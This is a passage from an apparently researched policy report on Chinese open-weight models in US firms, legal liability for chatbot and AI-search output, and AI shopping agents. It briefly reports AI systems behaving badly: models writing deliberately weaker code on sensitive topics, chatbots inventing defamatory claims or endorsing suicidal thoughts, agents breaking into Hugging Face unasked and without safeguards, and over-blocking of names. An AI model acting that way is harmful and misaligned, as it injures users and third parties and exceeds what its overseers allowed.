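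The report used three American companies as examples, and Bot Mutiny gives the figures. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. The maker of Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models.

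The chairs compare these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese firm, ZTE. The chairs think AI is a harder case in one respect, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. But some AI models may be easier to replace. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

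*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the 12 recommendations, which mainly restrict use. Federal contractors would be barred from using Chinese models in government work, and operators of critical infrastructure from using them for sensitive functions. Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would also cover the government's own systems and that agencies could grant narrow waivers. Other businesses could keep using the models.

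In October the Department of Homeland Security banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Restrictions on a government's own systems are the easiest to defend legally, because a government has wide freedom to decide what it buys and runs. Restricting what private power companies or hospitals use is harder and would often need a new law.

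Enforcement depends on knowing which model a product uses, and Composer 2's first customers did not know. The chairs therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", which lists the components in an AI system, and a standard for recording where models come from. Honest suppliers could comply fairly easily, but a supplier could still hide a model's origin by renaming it, so the government would need some way to check.

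A ban by country also relies on a rough measure of risk. According to Bot Mutiny, the report cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This is a good reason to keep those models away from a power grid, but testing might clear other Chinese models and find faults in American ones. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler 2026) argues that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. The chairs also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, and the results could show where the restrictions should be wider or narrower.

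American companies may not be able to count on a supply of Chinese models anyway. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that China was considering export controls on its own models, partly because of their cyberattack capabilities. Copies already in the United States would keep working, but their users might get no newer versions. The chairs' proposal for an American open-weight programme would reduce companies' dependence on Chinese models and give them a reason to switch without a ban.

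None of these restrictions would bind an attacker. The report's foreword describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Neither a purchasing rule in Washington nor a ban on Chinese models inside the banks would have stopped the attacker. The banks needed to find and fix the flaws in their own systems before the attacker found them, perhaps with the help of a similar model.

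## Liability for what chatbots and AI search say

A model's text can cause harm unrelated to dangerous capabilities. A chatbot can falsely accuse a business of fraud or encourage a distressed teenager to do something harmful. Courts deal with such harm mainly through liability, and they often must first decide whose words the text is.

### Carriers, distributors and publishers

Before the internet, American defamation law treated those who passed on other people's words according to how much control they had. A telephone company was a carrier and was not liable for what callers said. A bookshop was a distributor, liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a book was defamatory. A newspaper was a publisher, liable for a reader's letter much as if its own staff had written it.

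Online services did not fit this scheme well. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, which did not review its forums, as a distributor. Four years later a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it removed offensive posts. The free-speech group FIRE points out that anyone could expose even CompuServe to liability by sending a complaint. A large service would have had to investigate a huge number of complaints or delete whatever people objected to.

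Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which the U.S. Code titles *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. It stops courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Another clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Its stated aims include preserving a free market online and removing disincentives to develop filters. The immunity does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property, and since 2018 it has not covered some claims over sex trafficking.

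In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 also protects online distributors from liability for material they keep distributing after a complaint, and other courts followed. An American platform that ignores a complaint about a defamatory post therefore usually owes the victim nothing, though the victim can still sue whoever wrote it.

### Material contribution

A service loses this immunity if it helped create or develop the content. Many courts ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

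In a housing discrimination case against Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit gave the site immunity for what users wrote in a blank box about the flatmate they wanted. It refused immunity for a search system that the site itself had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, another appeals court protected Google after an entry in its search results wrongly suggested that a man had been involved in a child indecency case. Google's software had made only small changes to other people's text, such as removing spaces.

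Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a local builder. If the chatbot quotes a newspaper's false report that the builder was convicted of fraud, the newspaper supplied the falsehood, and the case resembles *O'Kroley*. If the chatbot instead confuses the builder with a convicted man of the same name, the company running the chatbot appears to be the only source of the accusation. The case is harder when a user tells the chatbot to write a post calling the builder a fraudster, because the user supplies the lie but the model makes it persuasive.

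### Bouck and Suddeth

On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in northern California decided two cases that resemble the last example. Scammers had used Facebook and Instagram adverts to push up the price of Chinese penny stocks. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) describes how the adverts in *Bouck v. Meta* promised high returns and led people to WhatsApp investment groups.

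The victims alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that turns an advertiser's message into new text and images. Seeborg imagined an advertiser who asks for an advert promising astronomical weekly returns and gets one that begins "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" The advertiser inspired that line, but Seeborg reasoned that it was "still the creation of Meta". He refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

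The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* were financial professionals whom the adverts falsely showed endorsing the shares. They complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the adverts. Seeborg held that Meta was immune, because the scammers alone had invented the endorsements and Meta's system would have promoted an honest advert in the same way. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026) let the plaintiffs rewrite their complaint.

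Neither ruling established what Meta's tools had done, because on an early motion like these a judge assumes that the complaint is true and asks whether the plaintiff could win if it were. *Bouck* got no further, because on 11 June Seeborg dismissed it under a federal law that bars many group lawsuits brought under state law over false statements about shares. The victims had argued that Meta helped to make the false statements in order to get past Section 230, but that argument made their case one that the securities law bars. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* calls this a "switcheroo" and notes that another judge dismissed two similar cases in July.

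Other courts don't have to follow Seeborg's reasoning on immunity, and they disagree about whether immunity covers amplification. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), the Third Circuit denied TikTok immunity in 2024 for its algorithm's recommendation of a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child, while other appeals courts have protected recommendations.

### The case for immunity

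The best argument that Section 230 covers AI output begins with the statute's definitions. The services it protects include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a program that summarises web pages digests content in the ordinary sense of the word.

The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter add that courts have long protected neutral tools, and that a generative tool works the same way whether or not its user is honest. It also produces nothing until someone gives it an instruction. The Congressional Research Service notes that two trial courts gave search engines immunity for the search terms they suggest, reasoning that a suggestion shows only what other websites and users have connected with a name. A language model is similar in that it predicts likely words from text that other people wrote.

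This argument is convincing when a chatbot summarises a source faithfully, but much weaker when it makes something up. Even a company that runs the kind of service Section 230 protects is immune only for information that comes from someone else. The news report about the other builder doesn't accuse the builder the chatbot named. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI text can go beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, and would then be unprotected. The two politicians who wrote Section 230 have also said that it doesn't cover chatbots.

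Some supporters of immunity want Congress to extend Section 230 to AI-generated content. The technology think tank ITIF urged this in *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023), fearing that a flood of lawsuits would stifle innovation. Senator Hawley proposed a bill that year to exclude generative AI from the immunity, but Congress has adopted neither change.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

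European law offers narrower protection than Section 230. German courts have generally held search engines liable for what they link to only after someone has notified them of an obvious violation. In 2026 a Munich court had to decide whether that rule extends to AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its links.

On 20 January, a search for the online publisher Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes". Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. The overview said that the business was known for dubious practices and lured customers into subscription traps, and it linked the business to unrelated companies. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the first source the overview cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

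Two related publishing companies complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview appeared eight days later.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, that the complaint had not shown an obvious violation, and that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Munich Regional Court I (2026) rejected these defences on 28 May. It treated the AI overviews as Google's own statements because they had their own wording, structure and advice, and above all because they contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court noted that Google could have compared the overviews with their sources, but had not done so even after the complaint.

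The court addressed readers' ability to check the summary by applying an old rule of German press law, under which a newspaper is liable for a false front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to verify it.

The court's most persuasive reason was that the publishers would otherwise have had little protection, because they could not sue the websites, which had never made the accusations. The same point applies in the United States. Section 230 normally leaves the victim of a defamatory post free to sue its author, but if it also covered claims a model made up, the victim might have nobody to sue.

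The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and made it pay 80 per cent of the court fees. Google said the overviews had already changed, but the court found that its system could produce the same claims again. The order is an interim injunction that awarded no damages, and the publishers did not have to prove that Google was at fault. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google planned to appeal, but no appeal decision had become public by early December.

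A Berlin court reached a different result on 1 June, in a trademark case about overviews that listed cheap imitations of branded perfumes. It treated the overviews as a format for search results, not as Google's own advertising. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) suggests that the rulings may be compatible, because the Berlin overviews closely followed the pages they linked to. Germany's highest civil court may soon settle some of this. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* notes that a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to that court in a related competition-law case.

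### Fault when nobody wrote the words

Under American defamation law, a plaintiff must prove fault to recover damages. A private person must usually show that the defendant was at least negligent about whether the statement was true. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. These tests are hard to apply to AI answers because nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does.

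*Walters v. OpenAI* was an early test. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT answered that Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In May 2025 a Georgia judge considered the evidence and ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors and Riehl soon established that the claim was false. Walters had suffered no damage, since Riehl neither believed the claim nor published it. Walters also failed to prove fault. OpenAI had tried to reduce mistakes and warn users, and the judge did not accept that it was careless merely because it released a model that it knew could make them, which would have brought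 the law close to strict liability.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, appears to have a stronger case against Google. It alleges that customers cancelled contracts because an AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company, so it can point to readers who believed the claim and to money it lost. The case moved to federal court and back to state court before any judge decided whether Google was at fault.

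A complaint makes fault easier to prove, because people at the company then know about a specific falsehood. A victim could also argue that the system's design was careless. Google's software has already found the pages that an overview cites, so checking whether they support an accusation of crime might cost very little, which would strengthen the victim's argument under Learned Hand's formula.

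A company may also struggle to argue that it lacked knowledge because a process was automated. In *Bouck*, Meta said that software, not a person, had reviewed the scam adverts. Judge Seeborg replied that this did not let Meta "claim it had no idea what was going on". Goldman fairly objects that the judge skipped the difficult question of when a company knows what its machine has processed.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

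Families of users harmed by chatbots have relied on negligence and product liability claims, because the harm often doesn't involve a false statement about anyone.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, as well as Google, which had close ties to the company. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as it protects the words in a book or a video game.

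In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the question open. She also ruled that Character.AI was a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

Older cases on books draw a similar line. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to apply strict product liability to a mushroom guide after two readers who relied on it ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. A chatbot is harder to classify because its design determines what it says. Some of its design choices consist almost entirely of words, such as whether it reminds a teenager that it isn't a person or continues a role-play after the teenager mentions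 suicide.

There are decent arguments for protecting AI output as speech. People have a right to receive information, whatever produced it, and developers express some judgement when they train a model to answer in a certain way. But no person chose the particular sentences that Setzer read. The right to receive information seems the better basis for protection, because it doesn't require courts to treat a machine as having opinions. It would still stop a government from banning chatbots that discuss abortion or criticise officials.

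Calling the output speech would not end liability. Newspaper articles are speech, and newspapers still pay damages for negligent defamation. A developer that claims an answer as its own expression also cannot easily argue in another court that someone else provided it. Character Technologies did not use Section 230 as a defence, and a commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that such companies doubt it applies to chatbots.

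In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with ChatGPT, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they allege OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. Proving this would help them show that a safer design was available.

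OpenAI argued that Raine had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Metz reported for Bloomberg. A contract term is a weak safeguard if the company can see that teenagers are ignoring it. But the family still has to prove that ChatGPT caused the death, which is difficult because many things can contribute to a suicide.

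A California judge grouped *Raine* with eleven other cases in February 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported in July that there were about two dozen such lawsuits, that there could soon be 50 or more, and that the litigation could last years. The campaign group Tech Justice Law announced three more lawsuits in October.

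Seeborg is also hearing a related federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April he refused to pause it while state courts dealt with a lawsuit over the mother's death (Daily Journal, 2026). That decision was procedural and did not address whether OpenAI was responsible.

The table separates early rulings from decisions on the evidence. No AI company has been found liable in any of the American cases it lists.

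| Case | Furthest decision | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| *Bouck v. Meta* | Early motion: no immunity if the allegations are true | Dismissed in June 2026 under securities law |
| *Suddeth v. Meta* | Early motion: immunity | Dismissed in March 2026, with permission to amend |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Judgment on the evidence for OpenAI | Decided in May 2025 |
| *Wolf River v. Google* | No decision on fault | Returned to state court |
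| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Early motion: most claims could continue | Settlement agreed in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | No decision on liability | Grouped with similar cases and still in progress |
| Munich publishers v. Google | Interim injunction against Google | Google planned to appeal |

### Who has to prevent the harm

If no immunity applies, the company that presents the answer to the user is usually the first at risk of liability. Google and Meta were developer, deployer and platform at once, so little can be learned from their cases about how courts would divide responsibility between separate companies. The Munich court relied on the facts that Google offered the AI to users and that only Google could influence its algorithms. A shop whose chatbot runs on another company's model also offers the AI to users but has much less influence over how the model works.

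It still makes sense to hold the shop liable, because it can limit the subjects its chatbot discusses and check answers against its own records. A Canadian tribunal used similar reasoning when it held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice. The developer is better placed to reduce how often a model makes things up, and a deployer that may have to pay for these errors has a reason to demand this in its contract. Victims may be able to sue both, because Section 230 denies immunity to anyone responsible for content even "in part".

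A platform that only carries AI-generated text has no new reason to act. If someone copies a chatbot's false accusation onto Facebook, Meta should keep its immunity under *Suddeth*, and the victim would have to sue the person who posted it or the company whose chatbot generated it. If the poster ran an open-weight model at home, no company generated the text or could have checked it. Losing immunity therefore moves control mainly to deployers, and through them to developers, but only where the model runs as a hosted service.

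### The risk of over-blocking

The usual objection to liability is that companies will block lawful material to protect themselves. Platforms that host other people's posts have a strong incentive to do so. Suppose a post earns a platform $1, and a complaint about it creates a 1 per cent chance of a lawsuit that would cost $10,000. The expected cost is $100, so the platform will delete the post even if it is almost certainly true. Craigslist did something similar in 2018, when it closed its entire American personal-ads section after Congress passed the exception for sex trafficking.

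An AI company can also correct its own text. After the publishers complained, Google's overviews began to include a warning not to confuse the publishers with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. After the Raines sued, OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to teenagers and announced parental controls and alerts for parents when a teenager may be in distress. Google suggested at the Munich hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but the court found that Google had offered nothing to support this.

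There is also some evidence that AI companies over-block. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever an answer would have included certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Such a block also hides true information and affects everyone who shares the name. OpenAI admitted that one of its tools had mistakenly blocked another name, David Mayer.

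These examples are too few to show how common over-blocking would become, but they suggest that the form of the duty matters. A company that must correct a specific falsehood after a complaint has less reason to avoid whole subjects than one that must pay for every error, including those it doesn't know about. The Munich court left open whether Google's duty to check should begin only with a complaint. Waiting for a complaint would be reasonable for defamation, where a prompt correction can prevent much of the damage. It would not protect a teenager in danger, because the first complaint may come from the parents after the child has died.

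## Agents that buy, book and browse for their users

A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may have spent the user's money before anyone notices a mistake. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, and widened access on 2 December. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Meta's rival agent, Muse, also acts through accounts the user connects.

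### The parties to a purchase

In November OpenAI added a way for Dots to pay. In *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, Pogorelec (2026) explains that users add a card to the wallet, then see a summary of each order, with the goods, the price and the chosen card, and approve it with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number. For now, only American subscribers to the Pro plan can use the wallet.

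A purchase through OpenAI's agent involves at least five roles, and OpenAI fills two of them. In this report, the agent provider counts as a deployer. Quartz (2026) reports that when the customer pays with a Visa card, OpenAI handles browsing, choosing and buying, while Visa authorises the payment and looks for fraud.

| Party | Part in the purchase | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model | How the model behaves in tests |
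| Agent provider | Runs the agent | The request and the agent's steps |
| User | Gives the instruction and approves the purchase | The items, the total and the card |
| Shop | Sells the goods and handles returns | The order, and sometimes that an agent placed it |
| Payment companies | Issue the token and authorise the charge | The amount and the shop, but usually not the instruction |

### A hotel room in the wrong Portland

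Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel in Portland for a conference. The conference is in Oregon, but the agent picks a non-refundable $600 room in Portland, Maine. The approval screen shows the hotel's name and the total, and the user approves the booking without noticing the mistake.

The user now has a contract with the hotel. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) notes that users deal directly with businesses, which keep control of prices and returns. American law would probably bind the user even without the approval. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can form a contract even if no person knew what the agent was doing. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, which applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person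 it binds.

That proviso could matter if an agent went far outside its instructions. A human assistant who does so might not bind the employer, in which case the hotel can sue the assistant. Nobody can sue a program, so a court would have to leave the loss with the user, the agent provider or the hotel.

The 1999 act also lets people undo some errors, such as typing 10 instead of 1, if the shop's automated system gave them no chance to correct the mistake. This rule is unlikely to help here, because the user's own software made the error and the hotel's checkout page probably showed the address. General contract law sometimes releases a buyer if the seller had reason to know of the mistake, which might cover an order for 400 rooms but would not cover one room in Maine. American law also gives online shoppers no general right to cancel. The EU gives them 14 days to cancel purchases of most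 goods, but this right doesn't cover hotel bookings on fixed dates.

The card offers little more protection. The $50 limit on a cardholder's losses covers unauthorised charges, and this user approved the charge in person. The wallet preserves the card's usual protections for disputes over things like defective goods, but nothing is wrong with the room. Global News reports that Visa will handle disputes over agents' purchases under the same basic rules as any others. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* says it is unresolved who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, but the user will probably pay if they approved the purchase.

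The user could try to recover the money from OpenAI, but OpenAI's terms of use in 2025 capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever was higher. Under a cap like that, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 of the $600, though consumer law in some states can override such terms.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The user would be in a better position if the hotel's own software had caused the mistake. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Another page on the site correctly explained that the airline did not give refunds after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the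 difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is persuasive. A customer has no reason to trust one page of a company's site more than another, and the company can check its chatbot's answers against its own policy.

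If the hotel's chatbot had wrongly said that the room was refundable, the user could make a claim like Moffatt's. But Moffatt had to show that it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. Unlike most people, an agent may read the whole website before booking, including the page with the correct policy. The hotel could argue that the user's software had the right information and failed to use it.

### California's AB 316

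California has banned an argument much like Air Canada's. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The State Assembly's final vote on the bill was 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether others were at fault. OpenAI therefore couldn't blame the agent for choosing Maine, but it could point out that the user approved the booking. The law also doesn't remove a liability cap from the terms of use.

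AB 316 covers people who "used" AI, so it applies to consumers too. If someone's agent reserved tables at ten restaurants for the same evening and the restaurants sued over the nine empty ones, the user could not defend themselves by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Some shops don't want any orders from agents. In August 2025 Amazon told bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to stay off its site, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. It used robots.txt, a file that lists the pages bots should avoid but can't block them.

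In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon had already sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop. Perplexity had declined to make the assistant identify itself to Amazon, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon complained that Comet gave customers a "significantly degraded" experience and said such services should respect a business's decision not to take part. Perplexity replied in a blog post that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

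Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), and temporarily barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon. She followed an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company had kept using people's Facebook accounts, with their permission, after Facebook told it to stop. According to FindLaw, she reasoned that Comet had permission from customers to enter their accounts, but not from Amazon. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order about a week later, SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported.

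On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order, mainly because of how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's own computer (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. On the evidence before the court, those servers never contacted Amazon's. The court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

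The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals. They found Amazon's argument about security risks "weak" because the company had offered little evidence. Bristows' *Agentic AI* notes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after the court had heard the case, and raises the question of whether the break-in would have changed the analysis. It probably shouldn't have changed much, since those agents were running without their usual safeguards and nobody had asked them to visit Hugging Face.

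The appeals court refused to reconsider on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint 11 days later. In it, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The accusation could matter a great deal because the ruling depended on what the servers do. No decision on the new complaint had become public by early December.

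### Who controls access to a website

WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on how hacking law applies to agents. Under the ruling, a shop can still block agents by technical means, and the court noted in a footnote that Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon told users in a pop-up that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the terms they had agreed to.

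The ruling may not protect agents that browse from the provider's own servers, because the provider's computers would then be requesting Amazon's pages, much as in *Power Ventures*. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) also suggests that an agent's design and how much its developer controls it may matter in later cases. It is odd for so much to depend on which computer requests a page, since the effect on the shop may be the same. This distinction also gives companies a reason to run agents on users' devices just to pass responsibility to the users.

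Eric Goldman, who hosts the blog where McCarthy wrote, suggests that Amazon might sue those users if they are the ones accessing Amazon. He worries that people could become liable for visiting a website without first checking its terms, but accepts that Amazon stated its wishes clearly and that websites need some power to keep out hostile bots. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief that raised the concern that Amazon's reading of hacking law would discourage journalists and researchers from collecting information online.

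Contract law is milder than hacking law. Breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime, and a shop can normally recover only what it lost, which may be almost nothing for a single order. In practice, a shop that objects to agents will mostly try to block them, which requires recognising them.

### Controls at the point of action

Web Bot Auth lets websites identify agents. The provider signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key. A signature is much better evidence than the "oai" tag on the requests to the Department of Education's website, because anyone could have added the tag. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, began work on Web Bot Auth in 2025, and OpenAI now asks shops to configure their firewalls to recognise it.

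A signature identifies the company behind an agent, but doesn't prove that the user wanted the purchase. Signing is also voluntary, so a provider that expects a shop to block its agent has a reason not to sign. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. Agents that do identify themselves may still have trouble buying things, because shops have spent years tuning their fraud filters to stop automated purchases. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI is working with several fraud-prevention and payment companies on this problem.

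Payment companies can limit the damage without understanding what the agent is doing. Visa says it ties each token to a specific agent and use, which should make a stolen token much less useful to a thief than a stolen card number. It has also promised spending limits and said that agents will be able to pay only merchants approved by OpenAI. A $300 limit would have stopped the booking in Maine, but also a $600 booking in Oregon. The merchant list might reduce fraud, but it would give OpenAI considerable power over where agents can shop.

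Permission is more precise when it covers a specific task. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, provides for signed records of what the user asked for and what they agreed to buy. If the first record specified Oregon and the second listed a hotel in Maine, software could stop the payment, or a bank could use the mismatch to settle a dispute. If the user had written only "Portland", the name of a city in both states, the records would not show which city the user meant.

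A log of the agent's steps could reveal problems that an approval screen doesn't show. When Microsoft researchers had agents shop in a simulated marketplace in 2025, the agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. A user who sees only one item and its price can't tell whether the agent ignored a better offer. But a full log may also contain the user's messages, address and travel plans. Comet already sends screenshots of pages from its users' accounts to Perplexity. Providers could reduce the privacy risk by deleting logs once the time limit for disputing a card payment has passed.

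Identification could also harm competition, because a shop that can recognise agents can exclude its rivals' agents. Amazon has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested a feature called "Buy For Me" that buys goods from other companies' websites. A fair rule might require agents to identify themselves but let the largest shops refuse them only for reasons such as security or poor service. Someone would then have to judge whether a shop's stated reason was genuine.

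The payment controls do not apply when an agent sends an email or cancels a reservation. App stores could refuse to list agents that take such actions without asking the user, but people can install a desktop browser like Comet without using an app store. Requiring agent providers to make their agents ask first would therefore work better.

Congress could also give banks and agent providers a stronger reason to prevent mistakes by treating any purchase outside the user's recorded permission as an unauthorised charge, which would limit the user's loss to $50. Banks would then press agent providers to prevent such purchases or cover the cost. Global News reports that banks are already worried about fraud claims over agents' purchases, and some customers would claim they had never wanted something they now regretted buying. Settling these disputes would require good records of what users had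 permitted, which would further reduce users' privacy.

### When the user should pay

It is fair to hold users responsible for their instructions, such as telling an agent to make bookings under false names, and for anything they can easily see before approving. The hotel booked in the wrong Portland is harder to judge, because the screen showed the hotel's name but may not have shown its location.

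Users will probably check less as agents improve. Jack Forestell of Visa, quoted by The Next Web, expects that after a thousand approvals an agent will ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI also expects users to delegate more over time.

Approving an agent's purchase without checking it can be sensible. Suppose an agent gets one purchase in 200 wrong, each purchase costs $60, and the user loses the full price of a wrong one. The expected loss is 30 cents per purchase. If checking catches 80 per cent of mistakes, it saves 24 cents on average, but if it takes a minute and the user values time at $15 an hour, it uses 25 cents' worth of time. Checking a $600 purchase saves $2.40, so it is worthwhile. If the agent improves to one mistake in 2,000, however, checking the $600 purchase saves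 only 24 cents, which is less than the user's time is worth.

Under Learned Hand's formula, a user is not careless to stop checking an agent's purchases once the burden of checking exceeds the expected loss. But if a provider's agents make ten million $600 purchases and get one in 2,000 wrong, the 5,000 mistakes cost users $3 million. The provider might prevent many of them with a single correction to the software, which would make it the least-cost avoider. A provider that invites users to stop checking should therefore bear more of the loss, but a liability cap based on subscription fees leaves more of it with users.

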